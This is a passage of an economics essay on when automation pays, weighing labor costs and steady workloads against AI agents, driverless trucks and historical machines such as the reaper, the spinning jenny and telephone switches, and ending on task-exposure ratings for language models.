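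Suppose an insurer receives 20,000 hail claims a year. It could process them on its own server, which costs $40,000 a year and handles 10 claims an hour, or pay an agent's supplier 50 cents a claim. Either way, setup costs $30,000 a year, or $1.50 a claim. If the claims arrive evenly, one server can process them all in 2,000 hours. If they all arrive in the four weeks after the spring storms and customers want prompt payment, the insurer needs three servers, even running day and night.

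| Cost per claim | Spread over the year | All in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's own servers | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Agent paid by the claim | $2.00 | $2.00 |

At $5 for a person's work, the insurer would automate the steady claims with either method, but the seasonal ones only with the agent. This suggests a test of which kind of utilization matters. If agents behave like dedicated capital, people should keep seasonal work, such as tax returns and university applications, for longer than steady work of the same yearly volume. If the chips are pooled and only setup is dedicated, agents should take over both at about the same time. This second prediction assumes that the setup can be reused from one season to the next. If a tax form changes every year, the firm might have to test its agent again each spring.

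### When the worker is idle

Irregular demand can even be a reason to automate, because people also cost money when they have nothing to do. Suppose a company pays someone $200 a shift to answer its phones overnight. If six customers call, each call costs about $33. On the day shift, someone paid the same answers 60 calls, at about $3.33 each. An agent would cost $2 a call on either shift.

| | Night desk | Day desk |
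|---|---|---|
| Calls per shift | 6 | 60 |
| Cost per call with a person | $33.33 | $3.33 |
| Cost per call with an agent | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Saving per shift, before setup | $188 | $80 |
| Saving per year, before setup | $68,620 | $29,200 |

If setup cost $30,000 a year for each desk, the company would automate the night desk and keep the person on the day desk, which has ten times as many calls. At both desks, labor is nearly all of the cost and the same agent answers the calls equally well. If "enough steady work" means a high volume of calls, the hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the day desk would be automated first.

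Any estimate that multiplies the minutes people spend on a task by their hourly wage will understate the gain from automating work that involves a lot of waiting. Six ten-minute calls take an hour, for which the worker earns $25. Measured against that hour, the agent's $12 gives a cost ratio of 0.48. But the company pays $200 for the whole shift, which brings the ratio down to 0.06. Night premiums add to the gain because they raise the worker's pay.

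The argument applies only when the company pays someone to wait. The joiner who designs one fitting a week spends the other days building things, so handing the design to an agent would free only four hours. A night clerk who also watches the building is still working between calls. The company also has to be able to end the shift, and if one call in six still needs a person, it may have to keep paying the full $200.

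Companies can also pool human workers. An answering service that takes calls for ten such companies would get 60 calls a night and could bring the cost back to $3.33 per call, so an AI agent would save little. Quiet desks are therefore the best candidates for AI agents when callers cannot wait until morning and outsiders cannot easily do the work, perhaps because it requires knowledge of the firm or access to private records.

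### Driverless trucks and taxis

Self-driving vehicles are a useful comparison because they run on AI software but still require dedicated capital. A truck in Texas cannot deliver a load in Ohio an hour later.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) surveys the costs of U.S. trucking companies each year. Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026) reports ATRI's figures for drivers as $0.818 a mile in wages and $0.210 in benefits. Together these are 44 percent of operating cost, well below labor's share in most office work. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) puts the average truck's distance in 2025 at 85,991 miles and the combined cost of truck and trailer at $0.404 a mile. For carriers that combine small shipments, the report gives some costs both by the mile and by the hour, and the ratio implies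 an average speed of about 46 miles an hour. If that speed holds for the whole industry, a truck is in use for roughly 1,900 hours a year, or 21 percent of the time.

Trucks sit idle partly because drivers need rest. TechSpot reports that trucks using the self-driving system of Aurora, an American developer, take about 15 hours to cover the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Under federal rules, a human driver must stop after 11 hours at the wheel and rest for 10. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* reports that, when the route was added, a company spokesperson said the trucks would carry an observer and comply with the limits on hours for the time being, so they were not yet using this advantage. The law firm Husch Blackwell writes that night service more than doubles how much each driverless truck could be used.

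Running a truck for more hours could save a trucking company about as much as replacing the driver. Aurora aims to charge at least $0.85 a mile for its driving system when the customer supplies the truck, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). A driver costs $1.03 a mile, so the system would save at most 18 cents. If the truck also covered twice as many miles and its yearly cost stayed the same, the cost of truck and trailer would fall by 20 cents a mile.

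The yearly cost would rise with use, because trucks wear out with mileage as well as with age. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora has designed its latest hardware to last a million miles. That is almost 12 years at the average truck's mileage, but under four years for a truck that runs 6,000 hours a year. If the hardware cost $100,000, wear would come to 10 cents a mile however much the truck ran. Interest, at about $4,000 a year, would fall from 4.7 cents a mile for the average truck to 1.5 cents for the busier one. Longer hours would therefore save about 3 cents a mile out of 15, much less than the formula for a machine with a fixed life suggests.

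Removing the driver also does not create freight. ATRI (2026) found that in 2025, when there was too little freight to carry, companies cut the number of trucks they owned by 2.4 percent and on average left another 10 percent without a driver. Driverless trucks therefore offer the most benefit where one customer has a constant flow of goods. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, describes one such contract, for 30 Aurora trucks to haul sand to oil and gas sites in the Permian Basin for up to 20 hours a day each. The contract is consistent with dedicated machines going first to steady work, although a few fixed routes are also easier for the software.

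Robotaxis aren't limited by a driver's shift, but they still spend much of the day without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026 and completed 4.08 million rides. No rider was aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. One explanation Hubbard suggests is that the fleet grew faster than demand. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. With 2,100 cars, each would have driven about 170 miles and given 21 rides a day. At an average of 15 miles an hour, each would have been moving for about eleven and a half hours a day and carrying passengers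 for about six, or 25 percent of the day.

Every $10,000 of a car's yearly cost adds $1.30 to the cost of a ride at 21 rides a day, and would add $3.42 at eight. Waymo has to predict demand in each city before it buys the cars. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company intends to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with borrowed money. An insurer that sends its claims to an AI agent takes a much smaller risk, since it loses only the setup cost if the claims stop coming.

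## Did costly labor bring earlier machines in first?

Employers in high-wage places usually own more machines, but high wages may not be the reason. Those places also tend to have cheaper credit and more engineers, and machines can raise wages by making workers more productive. Better evidence comes from events that took workers from some employers but not others, for reasons unrelated to machinery. Two such events affected American farms in the twentieth century.

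### The Mississippi flood

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters in the region relied on Black laborers and sharecroppers, whom they paid little and tried to keep from leaving. The Red Cross housed many of these workers in camps that local planters controlled, where guards beat people caught trying to get out. Afterward, many families left for Chicago and other northern cities.

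*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) uses the 1927 Mississippi flood to study how landowners respond when cheap labor leaves. It covers 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970 and compares flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the flood. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and the decline persisted.

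Between 1925 and 1940, the value of farm equipment in flooded counties rose about 81 percent relative to unflooded ones, or 46 percent after adjusting for differences in geography, such as terrain and distance from the river. Flooded and unflooded counties had shown no clear difference in 1930. Flooded counties also gained more tractors, but only about four extra per hundred farms by 1940.

Farmers could have used tractors to prepare and cultivate cotton fields well before the 1930s, and replacing mules with tractors reduced the labor needed by about 30 percent, but Southern planters rarely did so. Tractors could do the same work in flooded and unflooded counties, but the supply of low-wage workers differed. The planters' long delay in buying tractors therefore fits the hypothesis that costly labor leads to earlier mechanization.

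The machinery gap between flooded counties and other counties widened for decades. If landowners had only been replacing equipment that the flood destroyed with newer models, the gap should have opened at once and closed as other counties modernized. The number of mules and horses also recovered, so planters were not just swapping old equipment for new. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar rise in machinery in counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood.

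The study has no county wage data, so it shows that low-paid workers left but not how much pay rose. White newcomers also replaced many of those who left, and total population barely changed. Still, the planters' behavior suggests that labor costs led them to mechanize. They fought to keep their workers, and the value of their land did not jump when they mechanized, so tractors were probably their second choice.

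### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, the United States admitted Mexican farm workers, called braceros, on seasonal contracts. At its height, the program supplied almost half a million workers a year. The government made braceros more expensive to hire starting in 1962 and ended the program on December 31, 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states by the share of their seasonal farm workers who were braceros in 1955. For a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, the paper's model implies that wages would have risen about 12 percent if farmers had not changed how they farmed, and about 3 percent if they had only bought more of their usual equipment. Wages actually rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros, and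 the estimates were precise enough to rule out both predictions. Farms in those states did not hire more Americans either.

Clemens and colleagues argue that growers instead changed their methods where they could. California's tomato growers, the largest users of bracero labor, could buy a harvesting machine from about 1960. It roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers wanted it. According to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a history of the harvester by The Henry Ford museum, machines picked about 0.5 percent of California's tomatoes in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966, and nearly all by 1970. Ohio, which had almost no braceros to lose, saw no such jump. Only these two states have yearly figures on tomato harvesters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

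Other crops provide a test of the rival view that machines take over tasks in the order they become able to do them. Growers of many crops lost workers at the same time, but only some could buy a machine to do the work.

| Crop | Machine available in 1964? | Production after 1964, relative to states that lost fewer braceros |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, cotton | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | For some of the work | Larger and longer fall |
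| Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No | Large, lasting fall |

Citrus was the exception. It had no comparable machine either, but its production did not show the same large fall after 1964.

The rival view fits lettuce and strawberries. Losing their workers gave growers a strong reason to automate, but they had no suitable machine and mostly grew less. The view fits tomatoes less well. A harvester had been on sale for several years, but growers switched to it in large numbers only when the braceros left. The machine may also have improved in those years, which would explain part of the increase in adoption, but improvement alone would not explain why California switched so much faster than Ohio.

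Voting records show that support for the program collapsed among representatives of states that did not use braceros, while representatives of states that relied on them supported it to the end. This suggests that Congress did not end the program because growers already had machines and had stopped defending it.

A shortage of workers brought in machines without raising wages. In the model, this happens when growers are already nearly indifferent between pickers and machines. As workers leave, more growers switch to machines, so the demand for pickers falls along with the supply. Anyone who looked for automation only where wages had risen would therefore have missed the tomato harvester.

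### The spinning jenny

The best-known argument that high wages brought in machines is about cotton. In the 1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that spun many threads from a single wheel. By 1788 Britain had about 20,000 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, although its government had obtained one in 1771 and promoted its use.

Allen (2009), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, explains the difference by calculating the return a woman would have earned by buying a small jenny to use at home in place of her spinning wheel. If *J* is the price of the jenny, *w* a day's pay, *S* the number of days of work it saves in a year, *m* the yearly upkeep and *n* the years it lasts, the return *r* is the rate that solves

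*J = Σ (w × S − m) / (1 + r)^t*, summed over the years *t* = 1 to *n*.

Allen estimates that a spinning jenny cost 840 pence in England and 2,800 sous in France. A spinner earned 6.25 pence a day in England and 9 sous in France, so a jenny cost 134 days' pay in England and 311 in France. He assumes that it lasted ten years and that yearly upkeep cost a tenth of its price. Most women spun part-time, so he counts their spinning as 100 full days a year. If a jenny tripled what a woman could spin in an hour, she could make the same amount of yarn in 33 days, saving 67.

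In England, a jenny cost 840 pence and saved 333 pence a year after upkeep, a return of 38 percent. In France, it cost 2,800 sous and saved 320 a year, a return of 2.5 percent. In India, the return was −5.2 percent, though Allen had to estimate both the jenny's price and a woman's wage there. Other investments paid about 15 percent, so only English spinners had good reason to buy one. When Allen varied the hours worked and the gain in productivity, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 percent, and the French return reached 15 percent only in the most favorable case.

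Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to Allen's assumption that a spinner would buy an expensive machine and leave it idle for 332 days a year. They assume instead that she keeps working 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn. The return on a jenny then rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France. If they are right, wages cannot explain why the French did not buy jennies.

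The disagreement is about utilization. In one day at the jenny, a spinner does the work of three days at the wheel, which saves two days' pay. If she uses it for *U* days a year, her yearly gain is 2 × *w* × *U* − *m*, whether she takes it as free time or sells more yarn at the old price. The table applies this formula to Allen's figures for all three countries.

| Days of use per year | England | France | India |
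|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (Allen) | 38% | 2.5% | −5.2% |
| 47 | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| 100 (Gragnolati and colleagues) | 139% | 54% | 41% |

To earn a 15 percent return, an English spinner had to use her jenny about 20 days a year and a French spinner about 47. Allen's 33 days fall between the two, which is why he finds that the jenny paid in England but not in France. Higher wages reduced how much an owner needed to use the jenny, as they did for the factory machine in the previous section.

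In his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), Allen restates his assumption that a spinner made 100 pounds of yarn a year at the wheel, and argues that the jenny lowered the cost of making that amount in England but raised it in France. Pseudoerasmus (2016) summarizes his defense in an economic history blog post, *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*. Allen cites his work with Jacob Weisdorf on working hours. He considers this work consistent with British households aiming for a fixed level of consumption and working less when they could reach it sooner. But in the original paper, he wrote that women bought jennies "to increase their production and thus their earnings", which fits his critics' assumption better than his own.

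The critics' assumption is also weak, because the price of spinning would fall if many spinners tripled their output. At half the old rate per pound, a spinner who kept working 100 days would still have earned a return of about 18 percent on a jenny in France and 64 percent in England, compared with using a wheel at the same pay per pound. So even a large fall in price would not restore Allen's result, although it would leave the French spinner little margin for risk on a machine that cost more than a year's full-time pay.

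Humphries and Schneider (2019) disputed the English wage, using large collections of records on hand spinners' output and earnings to argue that spinning was badly paid and that pay had not risen much before the jenny arrived. A lower wage reduces the value of each day of work saved. If the wage was 4 pence a day, the English return in Allen's main case would fall from 38 percent to 17 percent, and below about 3.8 pence the jenny would not have been worth buying. At 4 pence, it would still have been a better purchase in England than in France, because it would have cost 210 days' pay in England, compared with 311 in France.

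Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, argues that these records do not disprove his view. Much depends on how many hours the women worked. Allen had already interpreted low weekly earnings as pay for part-time work, which would mean a full day's wage was higher than the records suggest. Some of his evidence for short days comes from twentieth-century India, where spinners worked no more than four to six hours. Humphries and Schneider object that he does not explain why Indian hours should be a guide to Britain two centuries earlier.

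However, longer hours would not necessarily make the jenny a worse investment. If a woman earned 4 pence a day and worked 250 full days a year, her labor would cost more over the year than that of Allen's spinner. Allen's method would put her return on the jenny at about 69 percent, because the jenny would save many more days of work, though each was worth less. The objection is more damaging on timing. If spinners' pay did not rise before the 1760s, a rise in wages cannot explain why the jenny appeared when it did.

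Allen's finding that the jenny was more profitable in England than in France holds under every set of assumptions here, so wages help explain why the English bought more of them. The corrections weaken his other finding, that the jenny was unprofitable in France, because that depends on how much a spinner would have used it. If she could have kept it in steady use, something other than wages must have limited French purchases.

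### Robots and minimum wages

More recent studies have better records. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) examines aging, which makes middle-aged workers scarce. These workers do much of the manual work in factories, so industrial robots should spread fastest where workforces are aging fastest. Countries whose workforces aged faster did adopt more robots, and aging accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in adoption between countries. Within the United States, areas that aged faster were also more likely to have firms that install robots.

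Germany, Japan and South Korea are aging quickly and use many robots, but they also make a lot of cars and electronics, which robots are good at assembling. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also compare industries. Aging had the strongest effect in industries that relied most on middle-aged workers and had the most tasks that robots could do. As with the braceros' crops, scarce labor had the most effect where a machine was available.

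A minimum wage increase is closer to a direct test of labor costs, since it raises some workers' pay by law. In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) use American data from 1980 to 2015 and classify jobs as automatable if they consist largely of routine tasks. They estimate that a $1 increase in the minimum wage lowered the automatable share of low-skilled workers' jobs by 0.43 percentage points. The effect is small, though larger in manufacturing. They infer automation from the kind of jobs that disappeared, without observing any machines, and employers could have cut those jobs for other reasons.

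In *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*, Aaronson and Phelan (2019) found that minimum wage increases were followed by a fall in employment in low-wage jobs made up of routine mental work, such as a cashier's, but not in those made up of routine manual work. Growth in other low-wage jobs largely offset the loss. The increases raised pay in both groups, so cost alone cannot explain the difference. It probably arose because computers could already handle payments and simple records, while machines for low-wage manual work were less capable or more expensive.

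### Where the machines came from

Wages explain much less about which machines exist. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, began work on a tomato harvester in the 1940s, and by UC Davis's account their prototypes failed for more than a decade while bracero labor was cheap. Tomatoes split, and clods of earth broke the machinery. According to de la Peña (2013), the project had little money and no research assistance, and the industry still did not make it a priority well into the 1950s. Growers became alarmed in 1963, when they heard that they might lose 80 percent of their cheap labor.

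By then the harvester was already on sale. It worked because the researchers had also bred a tomato firm enough to survive it, but that did not help with lettuce or strawberries. Expensive labor might have brought the harvester sooner by attracting more money, as theories of directed innovation suggest, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find more automation patents in countries that are aging faster. But growers of all these crops faced the same shortage in 1965, and machines for the crops that lacked them did not arrive in time to prevent years of lower production.

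Allen argues that high wages explain the jenny's invention as well as its spread, because England was the only place where the jenny would have repaid its development cost, which he puts at no more than £500. His own comparison shows that high wages were not enough. The Dutch Republic had them too, but it had no cotton industry, so nobody there had much reason to build a cotton-spinning machine. Gragnolati and colleagues also conclude that demand for an invention may be necessary but not sufficient.

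Wages are therefore more useful for predicting when and where employers will adopt an existing machine than for predicting which task machines will take over first, because the flood, the bracero program and the minimum wage mainly changed the price of labor across places. Only the bracero study compares several kinds of work that lost labor at the same time. In that study, growers mechanized some crops and cut back others, and the main difference was whether a machine could do the work.

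## Did earlier machines start where they had steady work?

The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, is a good test of the second condition because neighboring farmers usually paid about the same harvest wages but had very different amounts of grain to cut. If a machine needs enough work to repay its price, large farms should have bought reapers first, while small farms kept cutting by hand.

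Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented a rival machine the next year, but few farmers wanted either. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), McCormick sold two reapers in 1840, 29 in 1843, and more than 5,000 in 1859. Sales grew quickly in the mid-1850s, when the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and wheat prices rose. Historians long treated those prices as the main explanation.

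### The threshold farm

In 1966 the economist Paul David offered another explanation, in *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest*. Until the 1850s, he argued, most American farms were too small for a reaper to pay. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's calculation. If *C* is the price of a reaper, *d* the fraction of its value that it loses each year and *r* the interest rate, the reaper costs its owner

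*c = (d + 0.5r) × C*

a year. The interest rate is halved because, on average over the machine's life, the farmer has about half the price tied up in it. If the reaper saves *L* days of labor on each acre and a harvest hand earns *w* a day, the smallest acreage of grain that justifies buying one is

*S = c / (L × w)*.

Suppose a reaper costs $120 and saves a third of a day's work per acre. The table shows how the threshold depends on wages, interest and the life of the machine.

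| | Yearly cost of the reaper | Labor saved per acre | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year life, 6% interest, $1.00 a day | $15.60 | $0.33 | 47 acres |
| Ten-year life, 6% interest, $1.35 a day | $15.60 | $0.45 | 35 acres |
| Five-year life, 10% interest, $1.35 a day | $30.00 | $0.45 | 67 acres |

The first two rows are close to David's own results. He put the threshold at about 46 acres of grain at the start of the 1850s and about 35 acres a few years later, mainly because railroad building had made labor more expensive relative to reapers. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* puts the threshold 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53 but only 5 acres above it in the next four years. About 11 acres of that 16-acre drop came from the lower threshold and 5 from larger average grain acreage.

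David's explanation combines the two conditions of the hypothesis. Higher wages lowered the amount of grain a farm needed for a reaper to be worth buying, and farms with more grain met that threshold first. This also explains why sales could jump without a jump in wages. If many farms have between 35 and 46 acres of grain, a modest rise in wages makes the reaper worth buying on all of them at about the same time.

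Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, disputed David's figures. An Illinois agricultural committee of the 1850s assumed that a reaper lasted five years, half as long as David had assumed. Credit was also expensive. In 1860 one maker charged $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, an annual interest rate of 29 percent. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, corrected an error in his first calculation and concluded that revising two of David's inputs raised the threshold by about 93 percent, close to the increase in the last row of the table.

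At that threshold, the average farm had less than half the grain needed to make a reaper worth buying, yet farmers were buying thousands of them a year. Either the buyers had unusually large farms or they expected to cut other people's grain as well.

### Neighbors with one machine

David had assumed that each farmer bought a reaper alone and used it only on his own farm. Olmstead checked this against random samples from the McCormick company's sales ledgers. Two or more people had bought the machine together in 24 percent of the sampled sales in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. He did not count a sale as joint if the second person only guaranteed the buyer's loan.

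Other farmers bought a machine alone and hired it out. An 1849 McCormick advertisement claimed that many owners had earned back the price in one year by harvesting for their neighbors. A customer quoted in an 1861 catalog had used his machine on his own farm and about fifteen others. Manufacturers printed such stories to sell machines, but farmers' diaries also mention sharing, and the going rate for hiring a mower in 1858 was 62.5 cents an acre. In Britain, some landlords bought reapers so that their tenants could hire them.

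When farmers share a reaper, no single farm needs to reach the minimum acreage, because the labor saved on all the farms together can cover the yearly cost. Suppose three neighbors have 20 acres of grain each, and the figures in the second row of the table apply. None has the 35 acres needed to make buying a reaper alone worthwhile. Together they have 60 acres, on which the reaper saves $27 of labor a year and costs $15.60, so each neighbor gains $3.80. A fourth neighbor with only five acres could pay the same rate per acre and gain in proportion.

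A reaper still needs 35 acres, but those acres can belong to more than one farm. If sharing takes no trouble or expense, a farm's size doesn't affect whether it uses a reaper. David's threshold applies to each farm when sharing is too much trouble to arrange. Most cases fell in between, because neighbors had to agree on terms and move the machine.

Later evidence supports Olmstead on who used the machines. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) traced early buyers and found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among them. They concluded that local markets and exchanges for reaper work helped the machine spread quickly. In the ledgers, though, about three-quarters of reapers had a single buyer.

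The short harvest limited how many farms could share a reaper. Grain had to be cut within about ten days of ripening, and a reaper could cut around 110 acres in a season, enough for four farms with 27 acres each. The last farmer to use it risked losing grain, because overripe grain falls from the stalk. Neighbors whose wheat ripened together could not save much by sharing one machine among many farms, just as firms that all need a server at ten in the morning cannot save much by sharing one.

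Even a fully booked reaper was idle for about 97 percent of the year. It was worth buying without steady work if it had enough acres to cut during the harvest, much as an AI agent needs enough cases in a year. But a reaper could not cut more grain per day when everyone needed it.

### Ontario

Farmers in Ontario adopted the reaper about a decade later than those in the United States. Pomfret searched the county histories and settlers' guides of the period and found no sign that Ontario farmers shared reapers. Sharing would have been hard, because a reaper weighed more than half a ton and swamps, rivers and rocky ridges separated many farms.

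Pomfret also used maps of three counties to test whether farmers had suitable partners nearby. In York County, medium-sized and large farms had fewer neighbors of their own size than expected by chance, which would have made sharing harder to arrange. In Huron County, they had more. He acknowledges that this evidence is far from conclusive. The absence of records is not conclusive either, because no Canadian maker left sales ledgers as accessible as McCormick's.

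Pomfret applied David's formula to the full range of farm sizes, where David had used only the average, and assumed that farmers did not share reapers. His predicted number of reapers followed the actual number reasonably well from 1850 to 1870. He estimated that a farm needed nearly 250 acres, including land not in grain, to justify a reaper in 1860, but only 122 acres in 1870. Where farmers did not share reapers, the amount of work on each farm seems to have decided who bought first.

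Pomfret also found that better machines did the most to bring the threshold within reach of more farms, followed by larger grain acreages, with wages and machine prices last. The main improvement was the self-rake reaper, which cleared the cut grain off its own platform, so it needed one worker instead of two. In the earlier example, a reaper that saved half a day per acre instead of a third would lower the threshold from 35 acres to 23.

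The older reaper could already cut wheat, and the self-rake version did so with less labor, which made the machine worth buying on smaller farms. The self-rake reaper therefore gives the rival view little support. That view explains the 1830s and 1840s better. Hussey's machine clogged in damp grain, and McCormick later admitted that the two reapers he sold in 1840 were not very useful. Rhodes notes that Olmstead faulted David for treating the reaper as if it had arrived fully developed. Some of the twenty-year delay therefore came from waiting for a machine that worked.

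Large farms may have been a result of mechanization as well as a cause. A farmer with a reaper could sow more wheat without worrying about finding harvest hands, and contemporaries reported that farmers did so. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead later found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting tractors made farms larger. Simply comparing the sizes of farms with and without machines will therefore exaggerate how much work a farmer needed to have before adopting one.

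### Threshing crews and combines

Small farms could use a threshing machine, which separates grain from straw, without buying one, so its high price need not have made them adopt it later than the reaper. In 1869 a typical Midwestern thresher cost $500 to $1,000, several times as much as a reaper, and needed nine workers and ten horses' worth of power. Few farmers in the region bought one. Instead, crews traveled from farm to farm with their own machine and charged about five cents a bushel.

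At a typical yield of 20 bushels an acre, a farm with 25 acres of wheat produced 500 bushels. A crew whose thresher handled 400 bushels a day would finish in a little over a day and charge $25. To take in $500, before paying its workers and feeding its horses, the crew would need to thresh 10,000 bushels, the crop of 20 such farms, which would take about 25 days.

A reaper could not have served 20 farms, because the grain would have spoiled before the machine reached the last one. Cut grain keeps in a stack, so threshing crews could visit farms one after another over a much longer season. Whether farms could share a machine depended more on how long the work could wait than on the machine's price. Sharing was most useful for farms that had too little work to justify buying a machine and could wait their turn.

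Combines, which cut and thresh in one pass, raised the problem of timing again. *The Combine Harvester in Missouri* asked 39 owners of ten-foot combines how much grain a farmer needed to justify owning one. Their answers ranged from about 70 to 200 acres and averaged 116, while the minimum based on cost records was 70 to 80. The owners may have been allowing for bad weather and breakdowns, which are easy to leave out of a cost calculation. If other buyers are equally cautious, machines will reach moderately busy farms later than a formula like David's predicts.

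A large volume of work also didn't help a machine that couldn't do it. Early tractors could plow, but they couldn't drive through growing corn without crushing it, so even the largest corn farms had to keep horses for work in the growing crop. Farm size affected who bought a tractor for plowing, but not which field tasks the tractor could take over.

### Telephone exchanges

Mechanical telephone switches displaced workers more directly, and they were much harder to share. In a manual exchange, an operator asked callers whom they wanted to reach and connected the two lines with a cord. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have studied how AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced these operators with mechanical switches.

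Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and a small exchange in La Porte, Indiana, began using his system the following year. AT&T started mechanizing only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross find that automatic switching was at first profitable only in large markets. AT&T extended it to smaller ones as equipment became cheaper or the number of customers grew.

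Large exchanges gained more partly because they had more calls over which to spread the cost of the equipment. But connecting each call by hand also became harder as the network grew. With *n* customers, the number of possible connections is

*n × (n − 1) / 2*.

A town with 100 telephones has 4,950 possible connections, and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. No operator could reach every line in a big city, so the city needed several exchanges, and a call from one to another usually took an operator at each end. Big cities therefore had both more calls and a higher labor cost per call. The telephone case supports the hypothesis as a whole, but it cannot separate the effects of volume and labor cost.

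AT&T mechanized its exchanges in large cities before those in small towns, and technical ability alone does not easily explain that order. An automatic switch had worked in a small town in 1892, and a large city was the harder engineering problem.

Small exchanges show the limits of the earlier night desk example, where paying someone to wait for a few calls made automation more attractive. A village operator also had many quiet hours, but a village had only a few operators' wages to save, and AT&T could not use its switch for another town's calls when the lines were quiet. Idle labor is a good reason to automate only if the machine is cheap to leave idle or other customers can use it.

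Mechanization was slow even after it began. AT&T mechanized more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940, and the last manual exchanges stayed in use into the 1970s. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the late start partly to how many other activities depended on operators. Customers needed dial telephones and numbers that a machine could process, and the company needed a way to bill for calls that no operator had handled. These changes added a setup cost to the price of the switches.

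*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that mechanized telephone switching at different times to study what happened to the operators, most of whom were young women. Mechanization eliminated most of these jobs, starting in the cities where AT&T had the most calls to connect. Ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of the workforce. Young women who entered the labor market after mechanization were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew.

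### What users could not share

Across these cases, the volume of work mattered most where each user needed a separate machine. AT&T could not move a half-idle switch to the next town, so small exchanges had to wait for theirs, in some cases for decades. Midwestern farmers could take a reaper next door, so a small farm could use one early if its neighbors had enough grain. Threshing crews could serve many farms in turn, so the size of each farm hardly mattered.

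Many firms share the computing that runs AI agents, as farmers shared threshers, but each firm has its own setup cost, as AT&T did with the telephone switch. A crew could thresh each farmer's wheat in much the same way, while AT&T had to reorganize much of its business around the switch.

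## How many exposed tasks are worth automating?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on work rest on exposure ratings, which ignore costs. They don't weigh the price of automating a task against the amount of work to be done, as nineteenth-century farmers could when they compared the price of a reaper with the acres they had to cut. The ratings are enough if the rival view is right, but the cost hypothesis predicts that many exposed tasks should turn out not to be worth automating, at least for a while.

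### How researchers rate exposure

Many recent ratings follow the method of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the U.S. government's task database. For each one, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. They chose among three labels:

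- *E0*: the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
- *E1*: the model alone, used through a chat window, halves the time.
- *E2*: the model alone does not halve the time, but software built around it could.

Annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models produced one set of ratings together with the researchers, and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 produced another. The human raters therefore knew the AI better than they knew most of the jobs, and they rated many general activities without seeing which jobs these belonged to. O*NET puts a casino cashier's cashing of checks and an online merchant's confirmation emails under the same activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", though only the merchant does the work entirely on a computer.

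The two sets of ratings agreed on whether a task was E1 about 81 percent of the time, only a little above the roughly 75 percent expected if each had picked its E1 tasks at random, since each set marked roughly 15 percent of tasks as E1. The two sets agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, as either E1 or E2, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. This suggests that people and GPT-4 had similar ideas of what software built on language models might do, but not of what a model could do by itself.

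The main results depend heavily on how much of that future software is counted. If only E1 tasks count, 3 percent of U.S. workers are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, based on the human ratings. If E2 tasks count equally, the figure is 49 percent. Eloundou and colleagues prefer to give E2 tasks half weight. On that basis, 19 percent of workers had at least half their tasks exposed and 80 percent had at least a tenth.

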